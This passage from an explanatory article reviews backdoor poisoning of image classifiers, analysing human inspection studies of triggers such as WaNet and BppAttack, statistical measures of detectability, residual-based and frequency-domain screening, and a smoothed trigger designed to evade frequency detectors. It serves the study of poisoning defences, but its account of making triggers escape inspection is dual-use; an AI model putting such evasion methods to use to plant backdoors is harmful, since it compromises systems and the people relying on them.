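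A small change can also make a picture look wrong. To test their WaNet attack, Nguyen and Tran explained to people how it worked and then asked them to pick out warped traffic signs. The images that participants detected most often include a circular sign that is not entirely round and a sign whose right edge is slightly curved.

Viewers could notice these faults without the originals because they already knew what the signs should look like. Distortion is especially easy to see in a circle, since a viewer can compare each part of the edge with the rest. Nguyen and Tran point out that real signs can have such shapes, for example if they are bent, but that few signs in this dataset do. What looks plausible to a viewer therefore depends partly on the other images in the dataset.

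WaNet applies the same warp to every image, so these two signs were more conspicuous because of their content. Their residuals may even be smaller than average. A warp mainly changes pixels at edges, and the outline of a plain round sign 24 pixels across passes through only about 75 of the 1,024 pixels in a 32×32 image. In a picture of foliage, the same warp would change pixels almost everywhere and produce a much larger residual, but viewers don't know exactly where each leaf should be. WaNet might therefore be harder to notice in photographs of frogs or birds than on traffic signs, the only kind of image in Nguyen and Tran's inspection test.

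## How well do people spot poisoned images in tests?

Several research groups have tested directly whether people notice triggers. Most report a fooling rate, the share of wrong answers people give when they try to tell poisoned images from clean ones. Nguyen and Tran's 2021 test of WaNet became the model for several later tests.

### Forty people and fifty traffic signs

Nguyen and Tran chose 25 photographs at random from GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs that they used at 32×32 pixels. For each of five attacks, they made a poisoned version of every photograph and mixed these with the originals into a set of 50. Forty people learned how the attack worked and what characterized its images, then judged whether each image was genuine. This gave 2,000 answers per attack, half of them about poisoned images.

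In their BppAttack paper, Wang and colleagues repeated the test with 25 signs and 40 trained people, and added their own attack. The table gives the fooling rates from both papers. The SIG attack adds stripes, and ReFool adds a fake reflection.

| Attack | WaNet paper: poisoned | Clean | All | BppAttack paper: poisoned | Clean | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% | 4.2% | 5.9% | 5.0% |
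| Blend | 1.4% | 10.1% | 5.7% | 2.3% | 7.2% | 4.7% |
| SIG | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| ReFool | 2.3% | 13.1% | 7.7% | 5.2% | 14.5% | 9.8% |
| WaNet | 38.6% | 17.4% | 28.0% | 42.0% | 21.8% | 30.9% |
| BppAttack | – | – | – | 50.7% | 48.1% | 49.4% |

One of the WaNet figures in the BppAttack paper is probably a misprint, because the average of 42.0% and 21.8% is 31.9%, not 30.9%.

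People recognised the older triggers easily. In the first test, their overall error rate was at most 7.7% for each of these triggers, compared with 28.0% for WaNet. Nguyen and Tran conclude that the warp is hard to detect even for trained people, and they describe the 38.6% error rate on poisoned images as not far from the 50% that random selection would give. They go further in the paper's title, where they call the attack imperceptible, and in its conclusion, where they describe the images as "natural and undetectable by humans".

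### Eyesight and suspicion

The 50% benchmark is misleading because a fooling rate on poisoned images depends both on how well people see the trigger and on how readily they call an image poisoned. Someone could get a fooling rate of 100% by calling every image clean, or 0% by calling every image poisoned, without looking at any of them.

People's answers about clean images show how readily they said "poisoned". In the WaNet test, participants wrongly flagged 17.4% of the clean signs. If they could not see the warp, they would have flagged about the same share of the warped signs, for a fooling rate of about 82.6%. The actual fooling rate on warped signs was less than half that.

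Signal detection theory offers a way to separate eyesight from suspicion. Suppose that every image gives a viewer some impression of oddness. Poisoned images seem odder on average, but the impressions vary, so those from clean and poisoned images form two overlapping bell curves. The viewer calls an image poisoned whenever the impression exceeds a personal threshold. A lower threshold catches more poisoned images but also causes more false alarms, although the viewer's eyesight hasn't changed. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

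d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the hit rate, the share of poisoned images that people call poisoned, and F is the false-alarm rate, the share of clean images that they call poisoned. The function z(*p*) gives the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If people flag clean and poisoned images equally often, d′ is 0.

For WaNet, the hit rate was 100% − 38.6% = 61.4% and the false-alarm rate was 17.4%, so

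d′ = z(0.614) − z(0.174) = 0.29 − (−0.94) = 1.23

Participants gave the right answer 72% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. The fooling rate depends on their caution as well as their sensitivity. With the same sensitivity, if they had been cautious enough to flag only 2% of the clean signs, they would have missed about 80% of the warped ones.

The BppAttack result is much closer to guessing. People flagged 49.3% of the poisoned signs and 48.1% of the clean ones, which gives a d′ of 0.03.

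Neither paper reports the uncertainty of its rates. If all 2,000 answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for WaNet's d′ would be about 1.1 to 1.35. But the same 40 people judged all 50 images, and some signs were probably easier for everyone. At the other extreme, if all 40 people always agreed, the test would contain only 25 independent judgments of poisoned images and 25 of clean ones. The interval would then be roughly 0.5 to 2.0, which still excludes 0, the value for guessing. For BppAttack, the same extreme assumption gives −0.7 to 0.7, so people may still have a modest ability to see that trigger on other signs.

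Pooling the answers also hides differences between people. A few participants may have spotted most of the warped signs while others guessed, but neither paper gives individual results. When people use different thresholds, d′ calculated from pooled rates tends to be lower than their average sensitivity.

The test supports the claim that WaNet is harder to see than the older attacks, whose d′ values in the same test range from 2.9 to 3.9. It contradicts "imperceptible" if that means people can't see the trigger. "Hard to notice" would be fair, especially since the participants knew what kind of change to look for and an untrained curator might well catch fewer warped signs.

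### Generated objects and larger images

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test with a different kind of trigger in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*. Their attack, VSSC, uses an image generator to add an ordinary object to a photograph, such as a harness on a dog. Another AI model checks that the object is present and fits the scene, and the attacker discards images that fail.

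Everyone can see the harness, so the researchers tested whether people could tell which harnesses were generated. They mixed 10 photographs with a generated harness and 10 that already contained a real one, and asked 40 people which were poisoned. The fooling rate, or share of wrong answers, was 58.5% on the generated harnesses and 44.0% on the real ones, or 51.3% overall. People flagged real harnesses slightly more often than generated ones, so d′ was about −0.1.

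This tests whether the images look plausible, which is closer to the curator's task than searching for differences from an original. But it only shows that people couldn't tell inserted harnesses from real ones. If the participants had known that the harness was the trigger, they could have found every poisoned image by searching for harnesses among ordinary dog photographs.

For the older attacks, the researchers kept the usual question and used 10 poisoned and 10 clean images per attack, which gave 800 answers each. The paper's classification images are 224×224 pixels, with 49 times as many pixels as the traffic signs. None of the three papers reports d′, but the pooled rates give these values:

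| Attack | WaNet paper | BppAttack paper | VSSC paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 2.9 | 3.3 | – |
| Blend | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| SIG | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| ReFool | 3.1 | 2.7 | – |
| WaNet | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| BppAttack | – | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Sample-specific noise | – | – | 0.8 |
| VSSC object | – | – | −0.1 |

The values above 3 are imprecise because they depend on a few mistakes. The WaNet values are more informative. Three teams tested the attack, and all found that people did better than chance but far worse than with patches or blends. Two of the teams were promoting rival attacks and had no reason to make WaNet look good, yet their participants found it slightly harder to see than Nguyen and Tran's participants did.

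Wang and colleagues found BppAttack almost invisible on small traffic signs, but in the VSSC test people caught 86.2% of its images and wrongly flagged 29.0% of the clean ones. The larger images in the VSSC test may have made the reduced colours easier to see. The VSSC team also used the BackdoorBench version of the attack, which may have kept fewer colours and so made the trigger more visible.

The two papers also differ on which attack is harder to see. BppAttack was harder to spot than WaNet on the traffic signs but easier to spot in the VSSC test. The PSNR scores from Tajalli and colleagues favour BppAttack, which matches the first result but not the second.

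### Choosing one image from a group

Other researchers show people several images at once and ask them to choose one. Because everyone has to pick exactly one image, a person's readiness to say "poisoned" doesn't matter. But the fooling rate expected from guessing depends on how many images are shown.

The table shows how much the fooling rate depends on the task. It lists the rates that signal detection theory predicts for a person with a d′ of 1.23, the sensitivity of the average participant in the WaNet test. The predictions assume that the person favors neither answer in the first task and that the images within each group are unrelated in the other tasks.

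| Task | Fooling rate from guessing | Fooling rate at d′ = 1.23 |
|---|---|---|
| Call each image clean or poisoned, when half are poisoned | 50% | 27% |
| Pick the clean image from a pair | 50% | 19% |
| Pick the poisoned image from four | 75% | 38% |
| Pick the poisoned image from five | 80% | 43% |

Fooling rates can therefore range from 19% to 43% for the same trigger and the same eyesight, so an attack with a 43% rate in one paper isn't necessarily harder to see than one with a 19% rate in another. A rate near 50% means people are guessing when they choose between two images, but it shows considerable skill when they choose from five.

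In their Poison Ink paper, Zhang and colleagues showed volunteers a clean image next to its poisoned version and asked which was clean. The 30 volunteers were 18 to 30 years old and all familiar with backdoor attacks. The images came from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Four older attacks, including a patch and a blend, had fooling rates of zero on both datasets. Poison Ink's were 53.3% on ImageNet and 46.7% on CIFAR-10, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is a demanding test for an attack because people can compare the two versions detail by detail.

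Zhang and colleagues say they collected 1,500 answers for each attack, but the published rates look more like the result of 60 answers each, perhaps two pairs per volunteer. All six non-zero rates are whole numbers of sixtieths (38.33%, for instance, is 23/60). With 1,500 answers, the counts behind these rates would all have to be multiples of 25, which is very unlikely by chance.

The conclusion depends on the number of answers. With 60 answers, guessing would usually produce a fooling rate between 37% and 63%, so Poison Ink's results on both datasets are consistent with guessing. With 1,500 independent answers, the range would be 47.5% to 52.5%. The CIFAR-10 result would then mean that people spotted the poisoned image slightly more often than chance, and the ImageNet result would mean that they tended to mistake the poisoned image for the clean one.

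*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* describes InvLBA, an attack on training images made by an image generator. In a test reported in February 2026, 20 people who had been told what triggers typically look like searched for the one poisoned image in each group of five, with 200 groups from each of three datasets. Guessing would give a fooling rate, or share of wrong picks, of 80%. The actual rates were 80.78% on CIFAR-10 images, 80.43% on ImageNet images and 79.45% on photographs of cars.

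The researchers call these results "statistically indistinguishable" from guessing but don't report a statistical test. The claim is probably right. The three rates are consistent with 4,000 answers per dataset, the total if all 20 people judged all 200 groups. If those answers were independent, guessing would usually give a rate between 78.8% and 81.2%, and all three rates fall within that range.

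This makes InvLBA's result the strongest evidence of an invisible trigger in any of these tests, but it has two limits. According to the paper, unavoidable flaws in generated images make triggers harder to identify, so the same change might be easier to see in ordinary photographs. The attack also succeeded far less often on the cars (39.9%) than on the CIFAR-10 images (98.3%).

In *Sneaky Spikes*, Abad, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) attacked classifiers that use event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of complete pictures. They showed 25 people with varying backgrounds in deep learning three clean images and one with a trigger, so guessing would find the trigger 25% of the time. On average, people found a stationary square 50.6% of the time, one that moved between frames 73.3%, and one whose position and colour an algorithm had chosen 84%.

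A neural network computed the fourth trigger separately for each input. At a strength setting of 0.1, 96% of participants found it, but at 0.01 only 4% did. The paper concludes that people can't detect the trigger at 0.01, but 4%, or one person out of 25, is well below the 25% expected from guessing. A group of 25 guessers would do that badly less than 1% of the time. One of the clean images may have looked especially suspicious and attracted most of the votes. A single odd image can have that effect if everyone answers only one question about a trigger, so the result is weak evidence of how people would do with a larger set of images.

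### Counting how many images people flag

In *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 22 people which faces they thought were poisoned. Participants flagged 2.3% of the clean images, 6.8% of the images poisoned by WaNet and all the blended ones. They flagged between 9.1% and 13.6% of the images with the researchers' own triggers, which alter features such as a smile or apparent age.

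Every rate in this study is a multiple of 1/44, which suggests that each person judged about two images per attack. If so, participants flagged three of WaNet's images and one of the clean ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study therefore can't show whether people can see WaNet's warp on a face.

Its larger differences are more reliable. People flagged 88.6% of the faces with sample-specific noise, a trigger that Li, Li and colleagues called invisible in the title of their 2021 paper. In the VSSC test, participants flagged 66% of the images with this trigger and 35% of the clean ones. The noise is clearly visible in some images, and participants in both tests detected it more often than chance.

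Participants flagged only 61.4% of the faces that had a white square, 20 pixels wide, in the bottom right corner, even though such a square is easy to see. Some people may not have looked at the corner, and others may have seen the square without finding it suspicious. In either case, their answers didn't measure whether the trigger was visible.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

The people who invent an attack usually also test how visible it is. In the WaNet, BppAttack, Poison Ink and VSSC papers, the new attack had the highest fooling rate. Han and colleagues' test is an exception, since people flagged WaNet's faces less often than those poisoned with the team's own attack. This pattern could arise without anyone manipulating the results, because researchers design new attacks to beat old ones, and papers about attacks that fail to do so are less likely to appear. But the inventors also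 choose the images, the strength of the rival triggers and what to tell participants. BppAttack's d′ was 0 in its inventors' test and 1.6 in another team's.

Each group had only 20 to 40 people. Some groups consisted of people who already knew about backdoor attacks or deep learning. These people may spot triggers better than typical curators, though professional image labelers might do better still. None of the studies compares experts with untrained viewers.

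The tests often collected many answers about few images. The VSSC test has 800 answers per attack but only 10 poisoned images. Adding more participants would make the estimate for those 10 images more precise, but it wouldn't show how visible the trigger is in other images, because visibility depends heavily on the picture.

Nguyen and Tran also don't say how large their 32×32 signs appeared on the screen, how far away people sat or how long they could look. The main accounts of the other tests don't give these details either. Another team could repeat one of these tests exactly as described, display the images at a different size and get a different result.

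The tests make detection easier in some ways than it would be for a curator. Participants knew that triggers were present. In the WaNet test and its successors, they also knew which kind, and half of the images were poisoned, far more than in a typical poisoned dataset. *SteganoBackdoor* (2025) describes a pilot study on text in which two of six PhD students found one poisoned sentence among 100, but it draws no conclusions because the study was so small and even that share was artificially high. In the WaNet test, the set also included the original of every poisoned sign, so an attentive participant might have noticed the same sign twice with slightly different edges.

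These features matter less for the claim that people can't see a trigger at all. If trained people who expect a trigger still can't find it, as in the InvLBA test, untrained people are unlikely to do better with the same images on the same screen. But the WaNet test, in which trained people could find the trigger, doesn't measure how often an unsuspecting curator would find it.

### Does a fainter residual predict that people will miss the trigger?

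None of these studies reports showing residuals to its participants. Nguyen and Tran call the difference unnoticeable in their caption to WaNet's residual, but they mention only the images themselves when describing the inspection test. The studies also don't test, image by image, whether a stronger residual makes detection more likely, and no such experiment on backdoor triggers seems to have been published.

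The Poison Ink paper comes closest, because it lists three measures of image change next to the fooling rates from its pair test. In the table, SPM is a faint checkerboard-like pattern, and LSB hides the trigger in the least significant bits.

| Attack | ImageNet: PSNR (dB) | SSIM | Fooling rate | CIFAR-10: PSNR (dB) | SSIM | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFool | 16.6 | 0.770 | 0% | 19.4 | 0.824 | 0% |
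| Blend | 19.2 | 0.792 | 0% | 21.3 | 0.881 | 0% |
| SIG | 25.1 | 0.899 | 0% | 25.1 | 0.825 | 0% |
| Patch | 27.0 | 0.992 | 0% | 25.7 | 0.983 | 0% |
| SPM | 38.7 | 0.967 | 38.3% | 38.9 | 0.988 | 16.7% |
| Poison Ink | 41.6 | 0.992 | 53.3% | 43.0 | 0.996 | 46.7% |
| LSB | 51.1 | 0.998 | 51.7% | 51.1 | 0.999 | 43.3% |

People always recognised triggers with a PSNR of 27 dB or below and made many mistakes with those above 38 dB. A very faint residual is therefore some evidence that a trigger is hard to see. But the table has no attacks between 27 and 38 dB, where WaNet and many other supposedly invisible triggers lie, so it can't show at what PSNR people begin to miss triggers.

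Within the fainter group, PSNR is less useful for predicting how often people are fooled. SPM had almost the same PSNR on both datasets, but its fooling rate was more than twice as high on ImageNet. LSB's typical pixel change is only about a third as large as Poison Ink's, but it fooled people no more often. Both fooling rates were close to the rate expected from guessing, so a fainter trigger couldn't raise them further.

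The other measures fail more clearly. On ImageNet, the patch and Poison Ink have the same SSIM to three decimal places, but the patch fooled nobody, while people did no better than guessing with Poison Ink. On CIFAR-10, SPM and Poison Ink both have an LPIPS of 0.0001, but their fooling rates are 16.7% and 46.7%. Even if each rate is based on only 60 answers, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

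*Sneaky Spikes* tested one trigger at different strengths. When the researchers raised the setting from 0.01 to 0.1, the share of people who found the trigger rose from 4% to 96%. The paper describes its human results as consistent with SSIM, but notes that a static square and the computed trigger could have similar SSIM scores even when the square was highly noticeable and the computed trigger could not be told from the clean image. Strength may therefore be a good guide for comparing versions of one trigger but a poor one for comparing different types.

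Many papers include no human test and rely only on the residual and the scores. For instance, Wang and colleagues call their dispersed-pixel trigger the least visible of those they compared on traffic signs because it had the highest SSIM and the lowest LPIPS. The patch in the Poison Ink test shows why a high SSIM is weak evidence that a trigger is hard to see.

Sun and colleagues gave people a visual aid other than a residual. They divided 15 people with a computer science background into three groups of five and asked them to judge whether whole classifiers contained a backdoor. The most successful group constructed possible triggers using pictures computed from a noise-resistant version of each classifier. Those pictures came from the suspect model and didn't require a clean copy of any poisoned image.

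An experiment could have one group of people look for triggers in the images, while a second group sees only the residuals, all at the same gain, and predicts which triggers the first group will miss. If the predictions were no better than chance for triggers of different types, a faint residual would be poor evidence that people won't notice the trigger.

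## What can an inspector find without the clean original?

An inspector usually can't compute the residuals published in papers, because the subtraction needs the exact clean source of each suspect image. Another photograph of the same stop sign can't replace it, since a slightly different angle or exposure changes the pixels far more than most triggers do. *CBV* (2026), which describes an attack on models that process both images and text, assumes that the attacker assembles the dataset and uploads it to a public repository, so the first version anyone else sees already contains the trigger.

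Some poisoned images never had a clean original. The attack in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* inserts its trigger partway through generating an image, so the attacker never has to produce a version without it.

### Comparing a copy with the public original

An inspector can still get the clean originals if the supplied dataset is a copy of a public one. Suppose a supplier offers a repackaged version of CIFAR-10. The inspector can download the original from its publisher and calculate a checksum for each image in both versions. A checksum is a short code that depends on every pixel value. Where the checksums differ, subtracting the original image from the supplied one gives the true residual.

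A program can test this residual for nonzero values, so nobody has to spot anything by eye. This makes a trigger hidden in the least significant bits as easy to find as a yellow square. The same comparison exposes changed labels and added images.

Finding poisoned images is harder if the supplier has resized or recompressed the pictures, because then every checksum differs from the original's. Compression that leaves a PSNR of 35 dB changes pixels by about 4.5 grey levels, nearly twice BppAttack's typical change on CIFAR-10. The inspector has to process the original the same way before subtracting, or look for images that differ from their originals in an unusual pattern.

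A match also proves only that the copy is faithful to the original collection. If the attacker poisoned that collection, both versions contain the trigger, so the residual is zero.

### Subtracting an estimate of the clean image

Without an original, software can try to estimate one. A denoiser smooths out fine irregularities, while a generative model replaces part of the picture with plausible content. If *y* is the suspect image, *x* its lost original and *x̂* the estimate, the estimated residual is

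*y* − *x̂* = (*y* − *x*) + (*x* − *x̂*)

The first term is the true residual and the second is the reconstruction error. The inspector sees only their sum.

For example, a trigger might raise a pixel of sky from 120 to 128. If the software reconstructs it as 123, the estimated residual is 5. The software might also reconstruct an untouched leaf pixel of 90 as 78, which leaves a residual of 12. The leaf then looks more suspicious than the trigger. A reconstruction with a PSNR of 30 dB is typically off by about 8 grey levels, which is more than WaNet changes the average CIFAR-10 image.

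Reconstruction errors can be large enough to cause errors in other software. *ODPure* (2026) corrupts images to disrupt triggers and then reconstructs them for an object detector. The corruption cut the detector's accuracy score from 78.3% to 42.8%, and reconstruction raised it only to 51.5%. The backdoor still worked 30% of the time. In *From Detection to Correction* (2025), Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues asked AI models to redraw poisoned photographs without the trigger. Most of the models failed, for instance by changing facial features so that the person was unrecognisable.

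An estimate of the clean image can also keep the trigger, in which case the residual doesn't show it. In *UltraClean*, Zhao and Lao (2023) made two denoised copies of each training image, one by averaging pixels with similar surroundings and the other by taking the median of neighbouring pixels. The copies of poisoned images kept so much of the added noise that pixel differences alone couldn't separate poisoned images from clean ones. A BadNets trigger still worked about 90% of the time on classifiers trained on the denoised copies.

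Zhao and Lao ran each image and its denoised copies through a classifier trained on the suspect data, then discarded the images whose outputs changed most after denoising. Discarding 10% of CIFAR-10 this way removed 88.8% of the images poisoned by the clean-label method of Tsipras and colleagues. On traffic signs poisoned with faint stripes, discarding 10% removed only 9.5% of the poisoned images, no better than discarding at random, and discarding 30% removed 39.9%.

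Generative models probably also miss triggers that leave a plausible picture. A model that fills a gap using the surrounding pixels will reproduce a colour shift that covers the whole image, and it may also reproduce a slight warp in a sign.

Small patches are a better target for restoration, because a model that can't see a patch is unlikely to reproduce it. In *Mask and Restore*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023) divided each picture into a 14×14 grid, hid three-quarters of the squares at random and had a neural network fill them in. They repeated this with different squares hidden, then used SSIM to compare the input with a picture assembled entirely from restored squares. Low similarity was supposed to mark the trigger.

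The restored pictures differed from the input at the trigger, but also in other details. The resulting scores were "very noisy", and the gap between triggers and clean areas was too small for a single threshold to separate them. The researchers had to add a second test, which checks whether hiding a square changes the classifier's prediction.

After this refinement, the method reduced BadNets success rates on CIFAR-10 from 99% to about 1%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 93.3% to 92.7%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, however, accuracy on clean images fell from 82.3% to 69.5%, even with the larger of two restoration networks. The method is designed only for triggers that cover a small area.

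A newer method checks for changes in the classifier's prediction instead of measuring pixel differences. In *Beyond Small Patches*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) divide an image into regions, ignore those that cover more than a quarter of the image, and replace the others one at a time with plausible content. If replacing a region changes the prediction, they treat that region as suspicious. They acknowledge that removing an ordinary part of an object can also change the prediction.

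In tests with four of the harder kinds of trigger, the method's false-positive rate was between 2.9% and 6.2%. After the method painted over the suspicious regions, three of the attacks succeeded at most 5.1% of the time. The input-aware attack, which gives each image its own trigger, still succeeded 16.3% of the time. The method is built for an operator with a running model, so a curator would first have to train a classifier on the suspect data.

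*SCR* (2026) compares a model's features with those of clean reference images. This doesn't remove the ambiguity, because a few references can't account for all the ordinary variation between images.

### Wrong labels, repeated motifs and near-duplicates

A person can sometimes find poisoned images without estimating any residual. The easiest clue is the wrong label in a dirty-label attack.

A classifier trained on trusted images can help an inspector narrow the search for poisoned ones. Tsipras and colleagues trained one on 1,024 such images and used it to rank 50,000 others by how badly their labels fitted. The standard dirty-label attack had been used to poison 100 of the 50,000. The 300 worst fits included about 20 of these, several of them plainly mislabelled, whereas a random 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

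The other 80 or so poisoned images stayed lower in the ranking, and they may be enough for an attack, since 57 were enough in the face-recognition attack by Chen and colleagues. But if the first 20 share a visible trigger, the inspector may be able to find the rest by searching for it. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* that mislabelled images are especially easy to remove when they share an object such as sunglasses. A shared object also helps the inspector distinguish an attack from labelling mistakes.

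Averaging all the images in a class can reveal a pattern that appears in a tenth of them, which someone looking at one picture at a time may miss. Suppose 500 of a class's 5,000 images have a white patch in the same corner, where clean pixels average 120 and typically vary by 60 grey levels. The patch raises the average there by 13.5 grey levels, while chance would move it by about 60/√5,000 = 0.85. Stripes that change pixels by 6 grey levels in the same 500 images would move the average by at most 0.6, which is less than the chance variation at a single pixel. WaNet's changes would largely cancel in the average.

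If the attacker leaves the source photographs in the dataset, as Gu and colleagues did, an inspector can find the clean original by searching for near-duplicates. A program has to do the search, because 50,000 images form about 1.25 billion pairs. It can then subtract one image in each matching pair from the other. The search fails if the attacker replaces the source photographs, and it returns false matches in datasets taken from video, which contain many innocent near-duplicates.

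Clean-label attacks have no wrong labels for an inspector to find, and some leave no repeated pattern either. Dao and colleagues trained face-recognition models so that one person wearing sunglasses would be mistaken for another. They altered correctly labelled photographs of the second person, using small changes computed to imitate the effect of the sunglasses on the model's features. None of the poisoned training photographs contained the sunglasses.

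The experiments used five pairs of people and altered 5% of the target person's photographs. With changes of up to 16 grey levels, the most effective method succeeded between 85% and 99% of the time. With a limit of 8 grey levels, it succeeded at most 23% of the time for four of the five pairs. Even an inspector with the clean originals would see only these small changes in the residual, with no sign of sunglasses.

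### Why most flagged images are clean

Poisoned images are rare, so most of the images that even a fairly good inspector flags will be clean. Participants in the WaNet test caught 61.4% of poisoned images and wrongly flagged 17.4% of clean ones. At those rates, inspectors checking a dataset of 50,000 images, 1% of them poisoned, would flag about 307 poisoned images and 8,613 clean ones.

They catch 0.614 × 500 = 307 poisoned images and also flag 0.174 × 49,500 = 8,613 clean ones. Only about 3.4% of the 8,920 flagged images are poisoned. If the poisoning rate is 0.3%, that share falls to about 1%. These figures are probably optimistic for WaNet, because the participants were trained.

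A detector that finds every poisoned image can still raise mostly false alarms. In one test, the detector in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) could find all the poisoned images while flagging 20% of the clean ones. At those rates, it would flag 500 poisoned and 9,900 clean images in this dataset, so fewer than 5% of the flagged images would be poisoned.

The number of false alarms can also vary unpredictably between training runs. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), an automated screen examined 50,000 unpoisoned CIFAR-10 images. It flagged 1,731 in one run, 1,499 in another and none in the other three.

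Small tests can hide this problem. Wahida and colleagues had five AI models vote on 100 images from each of three datasets, with 10% to 17% of the images poisoned, and they report 100% accuracy. About 250 of the images were clean, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%. That rate would produce 495 false alarms in the larger dataset, about as many as there are poisoned images.

A second inspection helps if it is independent of the first. The table shows the results when each new inspector has the same error rates and reviews only the images that every earlier inspector flagged.

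| Inspectors who must agree | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Share of flagged images that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 307 | 8,613 | 3.4% |
| 2 | 188 | 1,499 | 11% |
| 3 | 116 | 261 | 31% |
| 4 | 71 | 45 | 61% |

By the fourth look, most of the flagged images are poisoned, but the inspectors have missed 429 of the 500 poisoned images. Flagging an image when either of two inspectors objects catches about 426 poisoned images but also flags about 15,700 clean ones.

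Real inspectors' judgments won't be fully independent, because a bent or blurred sign looks odd to everyone. If they all flagged the same images, further inspections wouldn't change the result. A second inspection is more useful if it uses new evidence, such as the image's source or a near-duplicate.

The inspectors could also discard everything they flag. *Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense* (2025) accepts some extra false alarms because a missed poisoned image can do far more harm. Here, discarding would remove 18% of the dataset, which may be acceptable. When Zhao and Lao discarded 30% of CIFAR-10, accuracy fell only from 87.7% to 85.0%.

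But 193 poisoned images would remain, about 0.5% of the reduced dataset. That could be too few for WaNet, since Tajalli and colleagues used at least 2% for it on CIFAR-10. It could be enough for a trigger that models learn more easily.

Reviewing one class at a time concentrates the search. Suppose the dataset has ten equal classes and a clean-label attacker puts all 500 poisoned images in one of them. The inspectors flag 307 poisoned and 783 clean images in that class, so 28% of its flagged images are poisoned. They flag 21.8% of the class, compared with 17.4% of each clean class.

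With 5,000 images per class, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. But the gap could easily arise without poisoning, because people may flag more clean images in a class of round signs, where distortions are easy to see, than in a class of frogs. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, the gap shrinks to 1.3 percentage points. An attacker can also spread the poisoned images thinly across all classes, as in the IU attack.

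## Does a faint residual also escape automated screening?

People can't reliably see a change of one or two grey levels, but a program can count and average pixel values exactly. Some screening programs examine only the images, while others train a classifier on the suspect data and look for traces of the backdoor inside it. Both approaches have detected triggers with very faint residuals, but both miss some kinds of trigger.

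### Fine detail that photographs rarely contain

The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG also uses, describes an image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine. In an image of *N*×*N* pixels with values *g*(*x*, *y*), the strength of the wave with horizontal frequency *k* and vertical frequency *l* is

D(*k*, *l*) = *w*ₖ*w*ₗ Σₓ Σᵧ *g*(*x*, *y*) · cos[π(*x* + ½)*k*/*N*] · cos[π(*y* + ½)*l*/*N*]

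One colour channel of a 32×32 image has 1,024 of these strengths. The constants *w* scale them so that their squares add up to the same total as the squared pixel values. A wave's energy is the square of its strength.

The transform of a poisoned image equals the transform of the clean image plus the transform of the residual. A trigger is therefore easiest to detect at frequencies where clean photographs have little energy. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so most of the energy is at low frequencies, and it falls roughly as the inverse square of the frequency.

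Suppose the coarsest wave in a photograph has an energy of 500,000, and a wave 30 times as fine has about 560. Random noise with a standard deviation of 10 grey levels adds about 100 to the energy of every wave. This is negligible for the coarse wave but raises the energy of the fine one by 18%. A patch that brightens nine pixels by 200 grey levels adds an average of about 350 per wave, because a small block with sharp edges contains waves of every size.

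*Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) found extra fine detail in images with patches, watermarks, blended pictures and faint noise. It says blends have extra detail because they mix two unrelated pictures, but this can't be the whole explanation. At a blend ratio of 0.2, the blend keeps 64% of the photograph's energy at each frequency and gains, on average, 4% of the pattern's. The total rises only if the pattern has more than nine times as much energy at that frequency as the photograph. A second photograph would rarely have that much, but a cartoon with hard black outlines might.

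To build a detector, the researchers altered ordinary photographs by adding white blocks, coloured blocks, random noise, shadows or faint copies of other photographs. They trained a network to distinguish the DCTs of the altered photographs from those of the unaltered ones. The training data included none of the triggers used in the test, yet the network detected an average of 98.5% of poisoned images across three datasets.

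One of the triggers, from the 2019 attack that defined invisibility by similarity scores, limits the L2 size of the change. On CIFAR-10, the frequency detector caught 99.99% of images with this trigger, while a detector trained on the pixels caught 56.46%. The frequency detector had its lowest detection rate on the plain white square in all three datasets (90.5% on CIFAR-10), even though people find such patches easily.

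Half of the test images were clean, so the published accuracy and detection rates imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 2.3% of clean images on CIFAR-10. At that rate, in a dataset of 50,000 images with 500 poisoned ones, it would flag nearly all the poisoned images and about 1,130 clean ones, so roughly three in ten flagged images would be poisoned.

The detector worked less well on a dataset it hadn't been trained for. The table shows three versions tested on German traffic signs, with false-alarm rates calculated in the same way.

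| Training data for the detector | White square detected | Blend detected | Clean signs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 92.6% | 99.4% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.6% | 96.2% | 63% |
| CIFAR-10, then tuned with 100 clean signs | 96.0% | 45.7% | 17% |

The CIFAR-10 detector still caught almost every trigger, but only because it flagged most of the clean signs too. Tuning it removed most of these false alarms but made it miss more than half of the blends. The amount of fine detail that counts as unusual depends on the dataset.

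### Smooth triggers and later attacks

Zeng and colleagues then designed a trigger without the extra detail. Simply blurring existing patterns worked poorly, with an average attack success rate of 75.5% and a large loss of accuracy on clean images.

They had more success with a pattern optimised and smoothed at the same time. Starting from a blank pattern, they calculated how to change each photograph so that an ordinary classifier's prediction would move towards the target class. They removed the fine detail from this change, added what was left to the pattern, and smoothed the pattern again. With a tenth of the training images poisoned, the trigger succeeded 97.25% of the time on CIFAR-10, and accuracy on clean images fell by about one percentage point.

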